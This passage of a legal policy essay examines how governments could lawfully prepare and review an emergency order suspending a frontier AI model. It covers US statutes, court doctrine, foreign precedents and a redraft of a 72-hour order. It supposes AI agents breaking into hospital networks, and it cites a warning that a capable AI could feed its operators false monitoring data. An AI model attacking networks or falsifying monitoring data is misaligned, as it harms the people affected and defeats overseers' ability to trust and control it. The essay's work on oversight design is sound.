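This duty covers texts the president issues. The June letter to Anthropic came from the Commerce Secretary, so OLC had no automatic role in it. White Houses have also at times bypassed OLC on sensitive national security matters or overruled its informal advice, according to Michigan Public's *Key Justice Dept. Office Won't Say* (2017). In 2011 the Obama White House rejected the view of Justice Department and Pentagon officials and decided it could continue military operations in Libya without asking Congress.

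| Reviewer | Unused plans they can see | Who can dismiss or overrule them | Can they block a plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLC | Proposed presidential orders | The attorney general and the president | Only if the president accepts their advice |
| Agency lawyers | Orders their own department would issue | The head of the department | Only if the head accepts their advice |
| Military lawyers | Military operation plans | The defence secretary and the president | Only if commanders accept their advice |
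| Legislators with access to secrets | Whatever the executive shows them or the law makes it report | Voters and their own chamber | No, but Congress can change the law or withhold money |
| Inspectors general | Their department's records, with some national security exceptions | The president | No, but they can report to Congress |

Military lawyers would be important if a plan had the armed forces break into foreign computers to disable a copy of a model. Defense Department rules require lawyers to review operation plans, and a federal law forbids officials to interfere with the advice of the services' top lawyers. That law did not prevent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth from dismissing the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025.

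Inspectors general, who audit departments from within, are also vulnerable to dismissal. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice required by law. Legislators are safer from dismissal but have less access to information. For the most sensitive covert operations, the president may inform only eight congressional leaders, who usually cannot show the papers to their own lawyers.

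### Why American courts have to wait

Federal judges are more independent than any of these reviewers, but they cannot rule on a plan that nobody has used. Article III of the Constitution lets them decide only "cases" and "controversies", meaning real disputes between parties. In 1793 President Washington's government sent the Supreme Court 29 questions about American neutrality in the war between Britain and France, and the justices declined to answer them.

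A developer that learned of an unused order against its model and sued would probably fail for a related reason. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists challenged a surveillance law because they feared that the government would intercept their calls. The Supreme Court ruled that they could not sue because the harm they feared was not "certainly impending".

Judges can act earlier if part of a plan already binds somebody. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), the Court let drug companies challenge a labelling rule before the government had enforced it, because they had to pay to comply or risk penalties. Developers would face the same choice under a public rule requiring them to build a way to suspend their models. A government that issued this part of its plan as a rule could therefore get an early ruling on it, but no court could rule on suspending a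 particular model until an official decided to suspend it.

Congress has also given judges one task close to reviewing a plan. Under a 2008 law, the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves general procedures for choosing foreign surveillance targets without ruling on each target. But the government is about to use those procedures when the court reviews them, while it may never use an AI suspension order. A court that approved such orders in advance would therefore be more open to constitutional challenge.

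Canada's cabinet can ask the Supreme Court of Canada for an advisory opinion, which Article III bars US federal courts from giving. The court hears interested parties before it answers. In 2003 the cabinet sent it a draft bill on same-sex marriage, and in December 2004 the court answered three of the cabinet's four questions and declined to answer the last. Such opinions are not formally binding, but Canadian governments follow them. A cabinet could refer a draft AI suspension law in the same way, but it would have to start early, because the marriage reference took about 17 months.

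In France, the government must consult the Council of State before the cabinet adopts a bill. The Council is both the government's legal adviser and the highest administrative court. The government may ignore the Council's advice on a bill, and members who advised on a text cannot later judge it.

The Council has also ruled on a case much like an AI shutdown. In May 2024 the French government blocked TikTok in New Caledonia during riots. The Council's emergency judge declined to lift the block at the time, but in April 2025 the Council ruled that it had been unlawful. It accepted that the prime minister could cut off an online service in exceptional circumstances, but only for a limited time while officials looked for a narrower measure. The government had blocked the whole service without an end date. If officials had asked the Council about a draft of the order before the riots, they could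 have corrected both faults in advance.

### Eight questions for the reviewer

A reviewer can put the same questions to any emergency order:

1. **Power.** Which law allows each measure, and which official does it name?
2. **Facts.** What must that official find on the day, and from what evidence?
3. **Procedure and notice.** Whom must the official consult or tell, and how can the recipient answer?
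4. **Rights and compensation.** Whose rights does the order restrict, and who pays for the losses?
5. **Proportion.** Would the measure work, and would a milder one do?
6. **Third parties.** Who else depends on the service, and what will they use instead?
7. **Expiry.** When does the order end, and who may renew it?
8. **Next review.** When must lawyers look at the text again?

The reviewer first has to check whether the law authorises the order, because an order without a legal basis is unlawful however carefully its drafters limited it. The reviewer has to check this separately for each measure. For example, an order might suspend a model, require the company to preserve the model's records and forbid the company to talk about the model, and a law that supports one of these measures may not support the others.

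### The steel mills and the tariffs

The leading American case on emergency power without a statute is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, with steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The Defense Production Act contained a procedure for seizing property, but the government considered it too slow. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3, 55 days after the order, that Truman had exceeded his powers because neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorised the seizure.

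Later courts have relied mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which relates the president's power to what Congress has done:

- The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act.
- It is uncertain when Congress has been silent.
- It is weakest when the act conflicts with what Congress wants. The president must then have a power under the Constitution that Congress cannot limit.

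Without a statute, an order to suspend an AI model would probably count today as an action on which Congress has been silent. If Congress voted down the AI Kill Switch Act, the same order would look more like defiance of Congress. Several justices counted it against Truman that Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in 1947. A vote in Congress can therefore weaken the legal basis for an order prepared in advance, even if no statute changes.

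In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down tariffs that President Trump had imposed after declaring emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. He had relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which lets a president "regulate" imports but does not mention tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that Congress would not have hidden the power to tax in the word "regulate". No president had previously found this power in the Act, which the majority treated as strong evidence against it.

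The six justices in the majority disagreed about part of the reasoning. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the "major questions doctrine", under which a power of such importance requires clear permission from Congress. They refused to make an exception for emergency statutes and quoted Robert Jackson's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Sotomayor, Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson reached the same result through an ordinary reading of the text. Kavanaugh, in a dissent that Thomas and Alito joined, thought that "regulate" was broad enough to cover tariffs and that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs.

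A reviewer cannot assume that a majority of the Court would apply the major questions doctrine to an AI order, but all six justices looked for the claimed power in the text of the Act. Officials who rely on an old law that no president has used to stop a computer service should therefore expect difficulty defending the order in court.

### A 72-hour order, clause by clause

Suppose that on a Friday evening, agents running on an American company's frontier model are breaking into hospital networks in three states. The company has closed some accounts but will not take the model offline, because it blames a customer's software. The White House has a ready-to-sign order for the president:

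1. Under my constitutional and statutory powers, I find that [model] poses a serious risk to national security.
2. [Developer] shall immediately suspend [model] and all related systems.
3. [Developer] shall not disclose this order.
4. This order lasts 72 hours. I may extend it as necessary.

The first clause does not name a statute, and a reviewer would struggle to find one that authorises it. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a president "block" or "prohibit" transactions, so its wording suits a suspension better than it suited tariffs. But the threat must come largely from abroad, and the president may act only on property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Here an American company's model is attacking American hospitals. Even if contracts with foreign customers met the property requirement, the order could not cut off American customers.

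Export law would not apply to American users either. Commerce also could not easily strengthen its case by adding the model to the list of controlled items. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the list's category for model weights would have come from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025.

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, 2024) ranked the Defense Production Act among the most promising existing powers, but the Act seems better suited to making companies produce things than to making them stop. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, points out that its core powers of compulsion date from an age of steel mills and tank factories. According to the Institute for Law & AI, governments have barely used the Act's power to allocate goods and services since the Korean War. President Biden used another part of the Act to demand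 information from AI developers, so that part might support an order to hand over records. Congress had last extended the Act only to September 2026, so a reviewer would also have to check whether it was still in force.

The Communications Act's power over wired networks requires war or a threat of war. Its power over radio equipment also covers other national emergencies, but it is a poor fit for a model in a data centre, and Bullock ranked it among the less promising options. Lawfare rejected both that Act and IEEPA as a basis for compulsory government review of models, because courts would probably not accept such stretched readings. Suspending a model is more drastic than reviewing one, so the draft lacks legal authority, and only a new statute could fix that.

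Several proposals, none of which is law, would create emergency powers over AI. In November 2026 California published recommendations that include a power to order an immediate shutdown, and three members of Congress outlined a SAFE AI Act with a power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that neither proposal specifies what evidence would meet its test. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, has a more specific threshold. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the bill's emergency power applies to a "catastrophic risk", which includes 50 or more deaths or serious injuries.

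Suppose Congress passes a short Act that lets the Secretary of Homeland Security suspend a frontier model for up to 72 hours if the model is causing or about to cause death or serious injury.

The Secretary should sign the order instead of the president, because legal scholars disagree about when the president may control a power that Congress gave to another official. *Overlooked Orders* (Galvin, 2024) describes three theories. On the "unitary executive" theory, the Constitution puts the president in control of everything the executive branch does. Before she became a justice, Elena Kagan argued that the president may direct the official unless the statute rules this out. The law professor Kevin Stack would allow it only if the statute names the president. The Secretary's signature is lawful on all three theories, but OLC would not automatically review the order, so the plan should require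 an OLC opinion.

Almost any capable model might pose "a serious risk to national security", so a finding used to justify emergency restrictions has to describe what has happened. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that the Commerce Department enforce restrictions only on a written finding by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That is a good rule for a long suspension, but hospitals affected by an incident cannot wait for a written finding.

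For the first 72 hours, the Secretary could act on written evidence, as long as some of it comes from outside the developer. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable AI system could feed its operators false monitoring data. It would be harder for the system to falsify the hospitals' own records. The finding should also state whether comparable models behave the same way. Just Security pointed out that in June nobody explained why only Anthropic's models needed restricting. A blank space for the developer's name makes it easy for officials to single out a company they dislike.

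Normally the government must give a company notice and a hearing before it takes away something valuable. The Supreme Court has long allowed the hearing to come afterwards in an emergency. In 1908 it let Chicago officials seize and destroy food they believed was rotten, because the owner could sue later. An immediate suspension is therefore lawful in principle, but the draft does not give the developer reasons for the suspension or anyone to respond to.

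If the Secretary signed the order at 6 pm on Friday, it would end at 6 pm on Monday, leaving one working day for a court. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the June order, dropped its case once Anthropic's models were back, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. American judges can sometimes rule on a dispute that is over, if it ended too quickly for a court to decide it and is likely to recur between the same parties, but a company should not have to rely on that exception.

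A suspension may also restrict speech. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that officials who restrict access to a model impose a "prior restraint", a ban on speech before it happens, which American courts rarely accept. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court allowed officials to hold up speech only briefly and required the government to go promptly to a judge and prove its case. An order that only stops agents from acting on other people's computers is easier to defend, because it restricts conduct more than speech. Clause 3 plainly restricts speech, because it would stop the developer from telling customers why their service had failed.

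The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property. A company whose model earns $10 million a day would lose $30 million in a 72-hour suspension, but a court would probably not treat such a brief suspension as a taking. The new Act could still provide compensation for proven losses if a judge found that the order had no basis. Without such a provision, an emergency order can lead to a dispute over costs. *One year of Trump's "Energy Emergency" in Context and in Court* (Kranz, 2026) reports that in 2025 the Energy Department ordered a Michigan coal plant to stay open past its closing date. The first 90 days cost a net $53 million, and the department had no power to let the owner recover that from customers.

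Clause 2 is also too broad because it covers "all related systems". *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recommends matching the remedy to the danger, from a patch for a narrow jailbreak up to an emergency order for an acute threat. In this example, the developer could first remove the model's ability to act on other computers and leave its written answers available. That would also help third parties that don't need the model to operate other computers, such as a company that uses it to read contracts. One third party, Legion, told the court in June that the shutdown was doing it "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

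The 72-hour limit is sound, but the power to extend it "as necessary" would defeat it. An expiry date is a weak limit if the official who made the order can renew it alone. The Energy Department replaced its first order for the Michigan plant one day before it expired, then issued a third order for reasons very similar to those in the second. President George W. Bush declared a national emergency after the September 2001 attacks, and it was still in force in 2024 because presidents had renewed it every year, as the notices in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 1621* show.

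Under Rasser's plan, a government agency would spend 72 hours checking a claimed danger before issuing a temporary order. It would then have 30 days to publish a written decision, and the order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline. This leaves more time for checking, but the hospital networks would stay under attack during those 72 hours. The redraft below therefore begins with the short suspension and requires the independent check at renewal.

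| Fault in the draft | New wording |
|---|---|
| It names no statute, and its finding covers almost any model. | Under section [x], I find on the attached evidence that agents running on [model and version] have broken into [networks] and are likely to cause [death or serious injury]. Some of this evidence comes from outside [developer]. |
| It suspends far more than the system causing harm. | [Developer] shall stop this version from acting on other computers. If the break-ins continue after [two] hours, it shall stop all answers from this version, except to the users in Annex A. |
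| It silences the developer. | [Developer] may disclose this order. It shall keep the technical details in Annex B confidential for [seven] days unless a court decides otherwise. |
| It gives no reasons and no way to reply. | [Developer] receives a summary of the evidence with this order and may reply at any hour to [named official]. |
| The president can extend it without limit. | This order ends after 72 hours. I may renew it once, for 72 hours, on new evidence and an independent technical finding. Only a federal judge may extend it further. |

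Annex A would list hospitals, emergency services and the people investigating the incident. Those listed could keep using the model's written answers, but not its ability to operate other computers. The new Act would have to give judges the power to extend an order, because the Secretary cannot give a court new powers through an order.

Lawyers should review the text again at least once a year, after any relevant court ruling, as OLC did with a presidential draft in 2008, and whenever Congress changes the statute or developers change how they run their models.

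### Suspending rights under international treaties

Human rights treaties may allow a state to "derogate" in an emergency, meaning that it temporarily suspends some of its obligations. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows this in war or another "public emergency threatening the life of the nation", but only as far as the situation strictly requires. The state must tell the Council of Europe what it has done and why. It may never derogate from the bans on torture and slavery.

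Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, is similar, but it also requires the state to proclaim the emergency officially and protects more rights from suspension, including freedom of thought and religion. The United States has joined the Covenant but not the European Convention.

A government can draft the notice of derogation in advance, but it can derogate only when the emergency is present or imminent. A 72-hour suspension would rarely require derogation, because both treaties already let states restrict freedom of expression by law where national security makes it necessary. A plan to detain a developer's engineers without trial would be far more likely to require it.

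After the attacks of September 2001, Britain derogated from the Convention so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In 2004 its highest court ruled against the policy because British suspects who posed the same danger stayed free. That reasoning also bears on the June letter, which barred foreigners from using Fable 5, because the jailbreak, if dangerous, would be dangerous whether a foreigner or an American used it.

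### Cutting power to the data centre

If the developer ignores the order, officials might use a second text to tell an electricity company to disconnect the developer's data centre until the threat ends.

The Federal Power Act gives the Energy Department emergency powers over electricity, but in 2025 the department used them to keep power stations running. An order to cut off one customer would do the opposite. Another section of the Act lets the department order emergency measures when an attack threatens the grid, but those measures must protect the grid, and the agents in this example are attacking hospitals.

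Even if Congress filled that gap too, the order to cut the data centre's power would still be disproportionate, because backup generators would keep the model running. If officials also had the generators switched off, they would cut off every other customer in the building, which might include a hospital. Those customers have done nothing wrong, would get no hearing, and would have a better claim to compensation than the developer.

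| Question | Redrafted suspension order | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Needs a new statute | Needs a new statute |
| Facts | Passes | Fails unless officials know that the model runs only in that building |
| Procedure and notice | Passes | Fails, because other customers get no hearing |
| Rights and compensation | Probably passes | Doubtful, because other customers could claim compensation |
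| Proportion | Passes if the developer has built the partial measure | Fails, because backup power defeats it |
| Third parties | Passes if officials have tested the list of exempt users | Fails |
| Expiry | Passes if the new Act gives judges a role | Fails, because "until the threat ends" is not a date |
| Next review | Passes with a yearly date | No date, but easy to add |

Officials would do better to prepare an application asking a judge to order the data centre's operator to switch off the particular machines running the model, including their backup power. This takes longer than getting a signature, but it leaves the neighbours' machines running. The application would also need a legal basis, such as a warrant to seize computers used in a crime, which might be hard to get if nobody had intended the break-ins.

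### The Cato Institute's limits and the pandemic reforms

In October 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposed limits on emergency powers over AI, mainly those of state governors. Many state laws define a disaster as any "man-made" event that threatens life or property, and let the governor respond by suspending regulations, restricting movement or taking over private property. Lawmakers wrote these laws for floods, fires and enemy attacks, but a governor could use them against an AI company.

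The Institute wants an objective trigger for declaring an emergency, such as a finding by a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety or a laboratory's warning without outside review would not be enough. A declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, "such as 14 days", and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. Legislators would also list which powers apply to AI incidents and leave out the most sweeping, such as taking over property.

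Michigan's experience in the pandemic supports these limits. Its governor relied partly on a 1945 law that let her extend an emergency indefinitely. The state's Supreme Court struck the law down in October 2020, nearly seven months after she first declared an emergency.

Pennsylvania's legislature voted in 2020 to end the governor's emergency declaration, but the state's highest court held that he could veto the vote. In 2021 voters amended the state constitution so that a declaration lapses after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. Congress still needs enough votes to override a veto if it wants to end a national emergency against the president's wishes, as Kranz explains. *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (Somin, 2026) argues more broadly for reforming such powers.

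A 14-day limit would have made little difference to the June order. Congress would have had to approve the order by 26 June, the day Lutnick let trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and he lifted the remaining controls four days later. The limit suits a governor's general declaration better than the suspension of one model, where judges can act sooner than a legislature. The independent trigger is more useful, but it should apply when a 72-hour order is renewed, because the Institute wants officials to be able to respond in the first hours. The Institute's ban on taking over property is reasonable if a judge can still authorise the seizure of particular machines.

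### Objections to reviewing a plan early

A legal review can find serious faults in a plan before the facts of an incident are known. The reviewer of the 72-hour order could find its worst fault, the missing statute, without knowing anything about the incident. But critics who object that a review without facts is too abstract to be worth much are partly right, because nobody can judge whether an order is proportionate without knowing what the agents are doing.

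Reviewers can test the order on several invented or past incidents, including some in which officials should not use it. In the June case, the Secretary could not have completed the redrafted finding, because nobody had shown that anyone had used the Fable 5 jailbreak to break into a network. After this advance review, a lawyer in a real emergency would need to check only how officials had filled in the blanks, which might take an hour.

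A more serious worry is that officials will treat a lawyer's approval as permission. In 2002 OLC approved harsh interrogation methods for the CIA's prisoners. The Justice Department withdrew one of the main opinions in 2004, but in 2009 it announced that it would not prosecute interrogators who had relied on the advice in good faith.

Reviewers can reduce this danger by approving an order only for stated facts and for a fixed period, such as a year. The official who signs it should also have to write down why a milder measure would not work. These requirements will not stop an official determined to misuse the order, but they let a judge compare the stated facts and the official's reasons with what actually happened. Without any review, the same official could improvise, as happened in June.

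Published triggers may also help an adversary. If the government could act only after 50 deaths, an attacker might aim for 40. Developers could exploit the rules too. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing safety information if it can lead to enforcement against them, so the Council wants thresholds that do not depend on what companies volunteer. A trigger based on conduct, such as breaking into a hospital network, is harder to evade than one based on a number, because the attacker would have to give up the attack to avoid it.

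If the criteria are secret, a developer cannot know what the government considers dangerous and so cannot avoid it. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that rules that seem arbitrary also invite gaming and selective compliance.

A government can meet most of this concern with public rules and a secret annex. The public rules would state the legal power, the trigger, the official who signs the order, its maximum duration and how to challenge it. The annex would hold contact details, verification codes and the signals that monitors look for. Officials should not be able to use the annex to add a power or widen the trigger.

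Somebody outside the government has to check that the annex stays within the published rules. One model is Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, a senior lawyer from outside government who may read secret papers and whose reports go to Parliament. An American equivalent could read the annex every year and tell Congress publicly whether it complies.
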